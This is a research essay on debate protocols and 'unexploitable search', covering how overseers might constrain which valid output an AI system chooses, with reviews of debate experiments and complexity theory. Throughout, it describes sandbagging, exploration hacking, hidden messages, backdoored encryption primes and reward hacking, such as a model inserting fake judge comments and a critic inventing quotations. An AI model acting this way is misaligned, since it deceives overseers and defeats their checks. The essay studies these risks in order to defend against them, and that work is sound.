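The drift check restrains Alice by letting Bob raise one more kind of challenge. An overseer can similarly add questions about a finished output. After a debate establishes that a program meets its specification, the judge can ask whether the program has a security hole, whether it treats some users unfairly, or whether a better program exists. Each of these questions has a yes or no answer, so debate might settle it.

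Let W(x) be the set of valid outputs that also pass all the extra questions. If 1,024 programs are valid and each question rules out half of those that remain, six questions leave 16 programs, and Alice's choice shrinks from 10 bits to 4. If Alice had thousands of free bits, narrowing the set to a single program this way would take thousands of questions. But the overseer only needs to remove the harmful programs, and one well-chosen question might do that, depending on what kind of harm the system could do.

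### Harm that a judge can recognise

In the research advice example, the system leaves out a problem that the researchers have overlooked. A grader who reads this advice alone may give it 9 out of 10, since every sentence is sound. A grader who also reads an answer that mentions the problem will see what the advice lacks. Suppose graders prefer the fuller answer 90% of the time. If the reward is the share of comparisons that an answer wins, leaving out the problem lowers the reward from 0.9 to 0.1.

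This is why a reader of *Unexploitable search* called the omission sandbagging, and added that developers can always build such comparisons into the reward. The disagreement is partly about which reward function the overseer uses. The omission is a free choice if graders score each answer alone, because the adviser loses no reward, but it loses most of its reward if they compare answers. After someone defended the example in a reply, the reader narrowed the claim, saying that research sabotage can take forms that are not sandbagging but that this omission is sandbagging. That seems right, since an overseer can turn some free choices into ordinary mistakes by improving the reward.

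In its list of open problems, AISI suggests a protocol that lets debaters extend a solution that is correct but not the best possible. Bob could copy Alice's advice and add one sentence about the overlooked problem instead of writing a rival plan from scratch. The judge would then compare two texts that differ by one sentence, which is much easier than ranking two research plans.

Training can also make the judge worse at telling real objections from invented ones. Suppose that early on, the judge upholds 80% of objections to real flaws and 30% of objections to sound answers. A flaw lowers Alice's score by 0.5 points on average, so she learns which flaws Bob can expose and stops producing them. The judge might uphold 12% of objections to the subtle flaws that remain, and 10% of objections to sound answers that Alice has written just as carefully. A flaw now lowers her score by only 0.02 points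 on average, so she would include one if it served a hidden objective worth 0.1 points to her.

### Better answers that never come up in training

Even a perfect judge can reward only the answers a system gives. If a system would mention the overlooked problem once in a million attempts, and training consists of 100,000 attempts, the chance that it ever mentions the problem is about 10%. If it would mention the problem once in a thousand attempts, it would do so about 100 times, and the reward could make such answers common. To keep the problem hidden, a system therefore has to make the better answer rare, a strategy called exploration hacking.

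A comment on *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* gives an extreme example in which AI systems share a secret slogan that makes any copy misbehave. Developers could easily check a proposed slogan by showing it to another copy. But a system could output the correct slogan with such low probability that it never came up in training. The comment leaves open whether such a slogan is realistic, and whether this is sandbagging or a hard search that the system declines to help with.

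Developers can add human-written examples, which show the system some of the answers it has been avoiding. If each example had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a particular omission, 100,000 examples would expose it about ten times. To hide an answer, a system would have to be very confident that no person would think of it. However, a comment on *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking* points out that human examples do little once training aims beyond human ability, since the system can hold back by imitating people. The commenter could think of only one remedy, a training method that keeps a system trying a broad range of successful strategies.

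Buhl and colleagues use the term exploration guarantee for evidence that a system is not passing up high rewards. They do not yet know how to obtain one, but they suggest several tests. For example, developers could freeze Alice and continue to train Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, Bob has probably found no important new objection, though this evidence is weaker if Bob is also holding back. Developers could also compare the stronger system's usual answer with the best of many answers from a weaker, trusted model. If the weaker model's answer is better, the stronger system is underperforming.

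Buhl and colleagues consider this more tractable than detecting scheming in general, because the overseer knows what the reward is and only has to ask whether the system could earn more of it. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* expresses high uncertainty about how hard sandbagging is to prevent. It says developers will probably be able to train sandbagging away easily in some domains but have little hope of doing so in others, although careful countermeasures should lower the overall risk substantially.

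### Harm that nobody can demonstrate

The reader who raised the sandbagging objection accepted that some harms could be too subtle for people to recognise even with the best possible explanation. In other cases, as noted in the reply, a convincing argument may exist but be too hard to find.

This can happen in cryptography. Suppose an encryption program needs a public number N that is the product of two large primes, and any such product meets the specification. Alice derives one of the primes from a secret formula that she shares with an accomplice, who can then factor N and read every message. Making this N takes Alice no more effort than making a safe one. Bob, who doesn't know the formula, cannot factor N. Even if somebody gave him the two primes, they could look like any others.

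If Bob is a copy of Alice, he may know the formula, and the judge could check it as soon as he revealed it. The problem would then be exploration hacking again. But if Alice received the formula only for this task, or made it up and passed it to the accomplice elsewhere, even an honest Bob cannot reveal it. As with the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano encountered, his silence does not show that the answer is sound.

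The reply in the discussion of *Unexploitable search* argues that an overseer might still limit such harm without explaining it, by forcing the system to spread its choices over distinct solutions. In this example, an outside source of random numbers could pick the primes, which would make Alice's formula useless even though nobody had discovered it.

### Asking for proof that nothing is wrong

The judge could require Alice to prove that her output has no harmful side effects, instead of waiting for Bob to find one. Suppose a harm is something Bob can describe in a polynomial-length message and then defend in a polynomial-length debate. For debaters with unlimited computing power, the 2018 theorem then covers Alice's claim, because deciding whether any such harm exists is a problem in PSPACE. This definition excludes harms that the judge could never recognise.

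The claim is much harder to establish for limited debaters. Suppose the overseer lists 500 known kinds of harm and Alice says that her program causes none of them. All 500 of her answers must be right, so her argument has a sensitivity of 500 in the protocol of Li and colleagues. If exactly one answer is false and Bob knows which, he can point to it and the judge can check it. Otherwise, he has a 1 in 500 chance of choosing it. The length of the list therefore matters only when the harm is hard to find, which is when the overseer most needs a guarantee.

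No finite list of yes/no questions covers everything that could go wrong. If a debate covered 500 known harms, Alice could still cause one that wasn't on the list. Doubly-efficient debate cannot help here, because there is no agreed procedure for finding every side effect of a program or a piece of advice.

The debaters also have to agree on what counts as harm. AISI observes that most practical computations contain at least one unstable point, where a single mistake can ruin everything that follows. Its example is a debate that spells out the problem before turning to the evidence. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows the correct result at these points, an assumption AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Deciding what would count as harm in a new situation is probably such a point.

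Buhl and colleagues warn that Alice might exploit an unclear definition by using one term in different senses in different sub-claims. To defend a health app, she could take "harm" to mean physical injury in one branch and lawbreaking in another. A legal but damaging loss of privacy would then appear in neither. The judge, who sees only the last sub-claim, would not notice. Protocols with cross-examination can penalise such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

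Buhl and colleagues suspect that honest debaters face a further limit, because some truths can be known only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. A system that has seen thousands of experiments might recognise that a certain design usually misleads people, yet be unable to break this judgment down into steps a person could check.

If Bob must prove harm, any harm he cannot demonstrate gets through, whereas if Alice must prove harmlessness, the judge will reject many useful outputs that are safe. Prover-estimator debate already leans towards rejecting safe outputs. This protects the overseer, but a programming assistant would have little value if it could not get most of its programs approved.

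AISI proposes research on guaranteeing honesty, a weaker goal than correctness. It notes that the current theorems guarantee nothing for problems with no perfect answer, so a debate could output anything. A protocol that guaranteed honesty would return the system's best guess. An honest estimate that a program has a 30% chance of containing a harmful flaw would help an overseer decide whether to use the program, although it would not prove the program safe.

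### Two policies that no single answer can tell apart

No question about a single output can expose harm that does not lie in any one output. A policy is a rule for choosing an output for each input. Suppose policy U picks uniformly at random from the valid outputs V(x), while policy G always picks from V(x) by a hidden rule.

Suppose a test examines a single output and accepts everything U might produce. U might produce any member of V(x), and G produces only members of V(x), so the test also accepts everything G produces. This holds for a debate of any length before a judge of any ability. If the test makes random errors but accepts each valid output with probability at least 99%, it accepts each of G's outputs with at least that probability.

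An overseer could try to catch G by rejecting a few of the outputs U might give. Suppose V(x) contains 1,024 programs and G always picks program 700. A test that rejects only program 700 catches G every time and rejects U's output once in 1,024 attempts on average. But this works only if the overseer knows the hidden rule. If the rule is equally likely to point to any of the 1,024 programs, the test has the same 1-in-1,024 chance of rejecting an output from G as one from U.

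Asking more yes/no questions about an answer narrows V(x) to a smaller set W(x), but the same proof applies to W(x). The proof fails only when W(x) has a single member, because both policies must then give the same output. Benign search is therefore a property of a policy rather than of an answer.

### Judging many answers together

The proof does not cover a test applied to many outputs at once. Suppose a research group asks 300 times which experiment to run next, and each time there are two equally good options, one that tests hypothesis A and one that tests hypothesis B. U recommends the A experiment about 150 times, give or take 9. If G always recommends it, each recommendation passes on its own, but the probability that U would produce the same record is 1 in 2^300. Whether the record favours A is also a yes/no question, and a debate can address it if the judge has access to the whole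 record.

A more cautious G would favour A only slightly. The table gives the approximate number of consultations an overseer needs to detect this with 99% probability while keeping the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%. The last column applies when the overseer checks 1,000 features of the recommendations and does not know which one G is slanting.

| How often G recommends A | Consultations needed to check one feature | Consultations needed to check 1,000 features |
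|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 530 | 1,070 |
| 55% | 2,150 | 4,330 |
| 51% | 54,100 | 108,600 |

Checking a thousand features takes only about twice as many consultations as checking one, so a long list is practical. But the list must still contain the right feature, and most research groups would miss a slant of one percentage point because detecting it takes about 50,000 consultations, more than they would make.

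The overseer also needs to know what an unbiased adviser would have said. Real options are rarely equally good, and an honest adviser may recommend A 80% of the time because A is more promising. A habit can also produce a perfectly consistent pattern without any hidden purpose, as when a system always lists tied job applicants alphabetically. An uneven record is therefore a reason to investigate further. If Bob can show that the group has never run an important test of hypothesis B, the judge can recognise the harm, and debate is useful again.

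The pieces of evidence in a batch may also share a source of error. AISI warns that an overseer could become overconfident when an AI system supplies many pieces that look independent but are not. Suppose 20 studies each have a 10% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a million. If they all rely on the same dataset and are right or wrong together, the chance is 10%. AISI asks whether debate and similar methods could determine whether evidence is independent.

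*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this concern to AI agents that carry out safety research. Errors can occur in individual outputs or in how researchers combine them into an overall judgment. The research could then pass extensive human checks and strongly suggest that the next model is safe to deploy when it is not. This can happen even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, so a misleading body of work does not show that they have a hidden objective.

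A deliberate system can also use a secret key to make its choices look random to any observer with limited computing power. This mainly helps it hide messages. But to cause harm through its choices, the system has to make some harmful feature more common or put it where it does more damage, and an overseer who knows what to look for can measure that.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Another remedy for harm spread over several steps is to change the reward instead of the questions. A training method called MONA does this with myopic reward, which rewards the system for one step at a time. Pfau and Irving note that their problem overlaps with the multi-step reward hacking MONA addresses, but their proposal relies on randomness.

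Suppose a system writes a data-loading program on Monday and uses it to analyse data on Friday. The system could add an option that skips a quality check. The option looks harmless, so the Monday reward is 1 point with or without it. On Friday, the option lets the system make a weak result look strong and earn 0.9 points instead of 0.6. If training rewards the total for both days, the option raises that total from 1.6 to 1.9, so the system learns to add it on Monday. If the reward for Monday's work depends only on Monday, training does not favour the option.

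One-step reward therefore removes an incentive that training would have created, but not a hidden objective that the system already has. On Monday the two programs still earn 1 point each, so a system whose hidden objective favors the option can include it without losing points. In the research advice example, an overseer could apply one-step reward by scoring each consultation alone, and the adviser could still slant them all in the same direction.

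Combining MONA with extra questions can help. MONA's one-step reward keeps training from teaching the system to set up a trick over several steps, and the extra questions can remove harms that a judge can recognise, as long as the system does not withhold the answers that would expose them. But if 16 programs survive every question and all earn the same reward at each step, the system still has 4 bits of choice per answer, or 400 bits over 100 answers. To control how the system uses those bits, the overseer has to constrain how the system selects an output.

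## What debate experiments have measured

Experiments could show whether debate already limits how a system selects its outputs. Published experiments have measured whether a judge reaches the right verdict on a claim and, more recently, whether a system trained by debate produces more correct outputs. Researchers could also measure which of the correct outputs the system produces.

### Judging between two given answers

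In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. They reduced every multiple-choice question to two options, the correct answer and one wrong answer. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite options over three rounds, and a judge model then picked one. For comparison, the judge also answered alone and, in a separate condition, after hearing a single "consultant" that argued for the wrong option half the time.

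Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but not always more accurate than when they answered alone. When only the debaters could read the article a question was about, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the article helped more. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when it judged copies of itself.

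One of the questions asks how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes, and the two options are short programs. Many programs correctly compute the answer, five hours, but the judge sees one that does and one that doesn't. If both were correct, judge accuracy would have no meaning because neither verdict could be a mistake. A two-answer design can therefore show whether debate helps a judge tell right from wrong, but it removes any choice between correct answers before the debate starts.

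The same limit applies to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about short stories that the judge could not read. In a talk about this work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. He added that such experiments improve the supervisor's accuracy, whereas the aim is to train more accurate models.

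In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve after consultancy. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, so a starting accuracy below 50% is not surprising. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The theorems assume a reliable final judgment, and the human judges' 57.6% accuracy is well short of that.

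### Labelling answers that a system wrote itself

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the stronger model wrote its own answer. A critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge labeled the answer correct or incorrect. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule that transforms one grid into another.

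The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a score that weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge cannot score well by accepting every answer. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, baseline | Judge checked, debate |
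|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two differences are not statistically significant. In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge verifies the critic's claims. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Where debate did help, the whole gain came from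 the critic's opening statement.

In the experiment, judges assess a generated output, which is closer to a search task than choosing between two options is. However, each puzzle has only one correct grid. A contest problem has many correct programs, but they all receive the same label, so even a perfect judge would reward them equally.

As a side result, the researchers found mismatches between the specifications and the tests while running debates on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench. Debate can therefore sometimes expose requirements that a test suite misses, which reduces the free choices that the tests leave open.

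### Training on the judge's verdict

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used verdicts to train the system that writes the answers. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes to earn reward for bad answers. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, each with a reference answer that the researchers used to measure accuracy but kept out of debate training. Each debate had three steps:

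1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob receives the rest.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The judge alone solved about 67% of the validation problems. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

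In the baseline, which had no critic, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6%. With debate it peaked at 74.7%, and with rewards based directly on the reference answers it reached 77.3%. Debate thus closed about 45% (2.1 of 4.7 points) of the gap between using an AI judge without a critic and using the reference answers.

The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer who has no reference answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, Alice did not develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

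The result depends on limiting how much Bob can write. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues (2026) think that debate training will teach systems to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, although the solutions still became more accurate. A 150-word limit may be too short for Bob to explain a subtle error.

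When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge and no reply. An extra round can therefore be useful in training, even though it made no difference to the labels that Elasky and colleagues measured.

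In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions side by side, without a critic. This judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, so Alice learned to exploit it faster than a judge that saw a single solution. This complicates the idea that comparing answers will discourage harmful omissions, because a judge choosing between two correct answers may favor one because of a quirk in its preferences.

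### What the accuracy figures leave out

These figures measure whether debate training produces correct outputs. Each problem has a single correct final answer, so Alice is free to choose only her method, the order of her steps and her wording. Two solutions with the same final answer count equally towards accuracy, even if the working in one carries a hidden message. Kenton and colleagues (2026) note that a solution can also reach the right answer by flawed reasoning without affecting the measurement.

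The judge here is also instructed to decide only whether the final answer is correct, and the judge in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues only whether the solution is correct. Under these instructions, a critic should not win by pointing out a harmful feature of a correct solution.

One part of the study resembles a test of hidden objectives. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong final answers, and in some runs with the weakened judge they also told Bob to mislead the judge. Alice complied at first, sometimes clumsily, writing that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. During training, she learned to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy came close to that of runs without it.

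This objective was easy to remove because wrong answers lowered Alice's reward. Following an instruction to solve every problem correctly but hide a message in the working might have had no effect on her reward, like a choice between two valid programs. The experiment covers only prompted misalignment; Kenton and colleagues (2026) leave learned misalignment to later work.

They say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to "fuzzy" tasks, those without automatic scoring. In mathematics the judge can in principle check each claim against a definite truth, but research advice offers less to check against, so a persuasive but unsound objection may be harder to spot. Michael said in his talk that people often want something different from what they ask for, and that an overseer who sees only the request cannot reward what they left unstated. Researchers testing debate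 on fuzzy tasks would have to decide whose unstated preferences count before they could measure whether debate serves them.

### Selecting among many sampled answers

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker judge scored each pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if Alice drew several solutions at random and submitted the one with the highest score. They could strengthen Bob separately by letting him choose the most damaging of several critiques. The 28 questions covered programming, formal mathematical proofs and an earlier set of ARC puzzles.

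On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Strengthening the critic brought no clear further gain on any of the three task types, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest one.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic, which did not learn alongside Alice, was no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because selecting the best of ten answers can favour only answers that Alice already gives, while long training can teach her new tricks that a fixed critic has not encountered. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a stronger critic may start to matter once Alice has learned to beat the ordinary one.

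This design could also measure which correct outputs debate selects. If Alice draws 10 times from a pool of 50 programs and submits the judge's favourite, the submission will be one of the judge's top five about 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. If most of the 50 programs are correct, debate therefore strongly influences which correct program the user receives. The study reports only whether the selected program is correct. Running security tests on the same pool would show whether the judge's preferences make flaws more or less common.

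### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge may also reject a bad answer without understanding what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of debate and similar methods pay too little attention to this possibility. If a judge relies on a rule of thumb, such as distrusting answers that attract an aggressive critique, its verdicts may be right on today's problems but wrong on harder ones. Knowing the error would also let researchers tell whether a critic had found it or had persuaded the judge with a false objection.

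They therefore built datasets in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with expert notes on the errors in each flawed solution. A model must first classify each solution as correct or flawed and then identify any error. One subset of the programming data consists of arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misidentify its errors, so scoring only the verdicts would count all of these arguments as successes.

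The distinction matters in training because an objection influences what Alice writes next. Suppose her program fails on empty lists, and Bob wins by falsely claiming that it is too slow. The verdict is right, but Bob could make the same claim against a correct program of the same speed, so Alice may learn to write programs that look fast rather than ones that handle empty lists. Bob's invented quotations in the weakened-judge runs show that trained critics can make false objections, although Alice's accuracy still improved in those runs.

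Recchia and colleagues focus on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. Testing the choice among correct outputs would require a different kind of dataset, in which every solution meets the specification and experts have noted which ones have harmful side effects.

### Pfau's proposed test

When a reader asked how close unexploitable search was to controlling a mildly superhuman system, Pfau described an experiment that would make him fairly confident in the method. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with security vulnerabilities, then train it with the method. They would check whether the rate of vulnerable code returned to its original level in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of examples the model had imitated.

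For example, suppose 20% of a model's working programs are vulnerable at first, and training it to imitate 1,000 vulnerable programs raises the rate to 90%. The method would pass if it brought the rate back to 20%, and if undoing the effect of 10,000 examples took only about ten times as many steps as undoing the effect of 1,000. The target is the original rate rather than zero because ordinary models already write a good deal of insecure but working code.

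Pfau proposed the test for his own method, but it would suit debate as well. It would directly measure which correct outputs a model chooses, provided the researchers counted vulnerabilities only in programs that pass the functional tests. Otherwise a model could lower its vulnerability rate by writing programs that don't work. The researchers would also need a comparison run that rewards only functional correctness, because any further training might weaken the habit. If they told the judge which vulnerability to look for, a good result would show only that debate can remove a flaw somebody has already identified.

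Nobody appears to have published results from this test. The closest result involves ordinary safety training instead of debate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert exploitable bugs whenever a particular trigger appeared, and the behavior persisted through later safety training. Such a model can write secure code whenever the trigger is absent, so training that never includes the trigger has no exploits to penalize. Pfau's version has no trigger, which should make the behavior easier to remove. A method could pass his test and still fail on a model that writes vulnerable code only in rare circumstances, or one that uses exploration hacking to preserve the behavior during training.

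## Fixing one answer or drawing it at random

An overseer can keep Alice from choosing among valid outputs by fixing a rule in advance that singles out one of them, or by drawing one at random with randomness she cannot influence. Either method would extend the guarantee from the output's validity to its selection. Both require the debaters to do more than prove validity, and neither ensures that the output is harmless.

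### The cost of the first valid answer

A canonical answer is the valid output that a rule fixed in advance picks out. The most common rule takes the first valid output in alphabetical order, which computer scientists call the lexicographically first solution. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" from earlier has the solutions 010, 011, 101 and 111, so its canonical answer under this rule is 010.

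Buhrman, Kadin and Thierauf (1994), in *Functions Computable with Nonadaptive Queries to NP*, describe how hard it is to compute this answer when the task is to satisfy a logical formula. An algorithm with an oracle for NP can find the first satisfying assignment in polynomial time by fixing one digit at a time, asking the oracle whether each prefix can be extended to a satisfying assignment. The functions that such algorithms can compute form the class FP^NP. Mark Krentel proved in the 1980s that finding the first assignment is complete for this class, so a method for finding it could be used, with little extra work, to compute every other function in FP^NP, including the length of the shortest tour through a set of cities.

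Finding any one satisfying assignment may be easier than finding the first. The known methods choose each question to the oracle based on its previous answers, but in 1994 Buhrman and colleagues knew of no evidence that this was necessary. An algorithm might be able to write down all its questions beforehand. It could find the first assignment this way only if every function in FP^NP could be computed this way.

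The difficulty also depends on which answer the rule selects. Buhrman and colleagues cite a proof by Toda that finding the middle assignment in alphabetical order is complete for a class whose oracle can, in effect, count solutions. An algorithm can confirm that an assignment is the first by checking that none comes before it, but to confirm that it is the 501st of 1,001, the algorithm must establish that exactly 500 do.

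Some restricted kinds of formula are much easier. In the framework of *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae* (Reith and Vollmer, 1998), for each kind, either a polynomial-time algorithm finds the first assignment or the problem is complete for OptP, a class of optimisation problems based on NP. For example, if every clause contains at most two variables, a fast algorithm can answer each prefix question, so the first assignment is easy to find.

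### Proofs that can end in only one answer

Randomised algorithms are often faster than deterministic ones, but they may return a different valid output on each run. For example, a network may have several minimum cuts, which are the smallest sets of links whose removal splits it in two. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025) requires an ordinary randomised algorithm to find any minimum cut with high probability, whereas a pseudo-deterministic one has to find the same minimum cut with probability at least 2/3 on every run.

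Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, extend this idea to a judge who gets help from an untrusted prover. Their definition assigns to each input x that has a valid output one canonical answer s(x) from V(x), and requires the following:

1. Some prover can make the judge output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
2. Whatever a prover does, the judge outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3.
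3. If x has no valid output, the judge rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever a prover does.

Ordinary soundness allows a prover to lead the judge to any valid output in V(x). Under the second condition, a prover can keep the judge from reaching s(x) but cannot lead it to another valid output, except with the stated probability of error.

Their main example builds on the shuffling test for graphs described near the beginning. Given two graphs with the same structure, the task is to find a renaming that turns one into the other. Suppose the first graph is the chain 1–2–3 and the second is the chain B–A–C. Point 2 must become A, but point 1 can become either B or C. If we list the new names of points 1, 2 and 3 in order, the two valid renamings are BAC and CAB, so the canonical answer is BAC.

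When Alice submits BAC, the judge must check that no valid renaming starts with A. The judge marks point 1 in the first graph and point A in the second. If a renaming could send 1 to A, the marked graphs would have the same structure. Alice proves that they differ by passing the shuffling test, in which she repeatedly says which marked graph a shuffled copy came from. For graphs with 100 points, this method needs at most 4,950 tests. The judge can run them all at the same time, so the number of rounds does not grow with the size of the graphs.

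Goldwasser and colleagues also characterise the tasks that allow such proofs in a constant number of rounds. They are exactly the tasks that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time by asking yes/no questions for which both a true "yes" and a true "no" have constant-round proofs. Both are needed because the judge has to learn every digit of the canonical answer, so Alice must be able to prove that a digit is 0 as well as that it is 1.

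A well-chosen rule can make these proofs much easier. Suppose the task is to find a route through a network of one-way streets, and the canonical answer is the alphabetically first of the shortest routes. An algorithm can find the shortest length d, then check the junctions next to the start in alphabetical order until it reaches one d − 1 steps from the destination, and repeat this from each new junction. Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea to show that every search task a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory has a canonical version that such a machine can also solve.

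For some polynomial-time problems, a prover with limited computing power is enough. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives constant-round protocols in which, except for linear programming, the prover takes at most a constant factor longer than the best known deterministic algorithm. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) identifies efficient quantum algorithms with canonical outputs for a wide class of problems, including finding a triangle in a graph. It also notes that many quantum algorithms with exponential speed-ups measure a superposition of exponentially many candidate solutions, which makes the result random. If an algorithm's speed depends on that step, requiring one fixed answer may remove the speed-up.

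All these problems have precise mathematical definitions. Nobody has a comparable protocol for writing the alphabetically first good piece of research advice.

### What a single prover cannot do for every formula

Logical formulas in general are harder than graphs. Suppose Alice may send only one message, and a deterministic judge must then either reject it or output a satisfying assignment, which must be the same for every message the judge accepts. Hemaspaandra, Naik, Ogihara and Selman proved in 1996 that if this were possible for every satisfiable formula, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. *The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions*, a survey of such results by Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2006), notes that a general way of reducing two solutions to one would already collapse the hierarchy.

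The polynomial hierarchy is a series of problem classes, or levels, defined by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate. NP problems need only "there is". Second-level problems can involve deciding whether there is a move that succeeds against every reply, and each further level adds an alternation. The collapse in the theorem would mean that every problem on the higher levels already belongs to the second. Most theorists believe that no such collapse occurs, so they take the theorem as strong evidence that no general method for selecting one solution exists.

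The proof uses the supposed selection method to hold a tournament between formulas:

1. Combine two formulas of equal length into one whose solutions each solve one of the originals and say which. The method selects one solution, and the formula it solves wins the match. A formula with no solution can never beat one that has a solution.
2. Consider all the satisfiable formulas of that length. At least one of them loses to half or more of the others. Put it on a list, set aside the formulas that beat it, and repeat with those that remain. If there are a million satisfiable formulas, the list needs at most 19.
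3. Every satisfiable formula now either beats a formula on the list or is on the list itself. A formula with no solution loses to all 19.

The record of these 19 defeats would be a short certificate that a formula has no solution. Theorists doubt that all unsatisfiable formulas have such certificates, even given a ready-made list for each formula length.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the result to randomised judges and any constant number of rounds. If any NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP) had a pseudo-deterministic proof of this kind, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. But with polynomially many rounds, a single powerful prover can convince the judge that an assignment is the first satisfying one. The obstacle therefore applies to short exchanges with one prover.

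Two competing debaters avoid this problem, because if Alice submits an assignment that is not the first, Bob can present an earlier one. This exchange has the "there is, for every" form of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so a judge can identify the canonical answer after two moves.

The difficulty now falls on Bob, who has to find an earlier solution if there is one. Even a debater who easily finds one valid output may struggle to find another. *The Complexity of Finding Additional Solutions* (Farhat, 2026) constructs a search problem in which it is easy to find a first solution, and easy to find one more when any fixed number are already known. But when the list of known solutions may have any length, finding one more is as hard as any search task whose solutions are short and easy to check. Farhat built this problem to have these properties, and everyday tasks may be easier.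 Still, the result shows that when Bob offers no earlier solution, the overseer cannot infer from his general competence that none exists.

### When the fixed answer is a bad one

A canonical answer does not depend on Alice's hidden objective if the overseer fixed the rule without her help, but it may still be harmful by accident. Suppose 1% of valid programs have a security flaw unrelated to alphabetical order. The alphabetically first valid program then has a 1% chance of having the flaw. A rule that favours short programs could do much worse, because extra checks make a program longer. The insecure password check for Django described earlier was simpler than the secure one because it left out the dummy calculation.

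Fixing the answer also means that everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer, including any flaw in it. If 10,000 companies request a program for the same specification and each receives a random valid one, about 100 get a flawed program. If they all receive the canonical program, either none has the flaw or all 10,000 do, in which case one attack would work against every company.

For some tasks, a predictable answer is harmful. An encryption key has to be hard to guess, but anyone who knows the rule and has enough computing power can work out the canonical key. In the earlier example of a public number N made from two secret primes, the primes have to be chosen at random, because if the rule were to take the first two suitable primes, every attacker could factor N.

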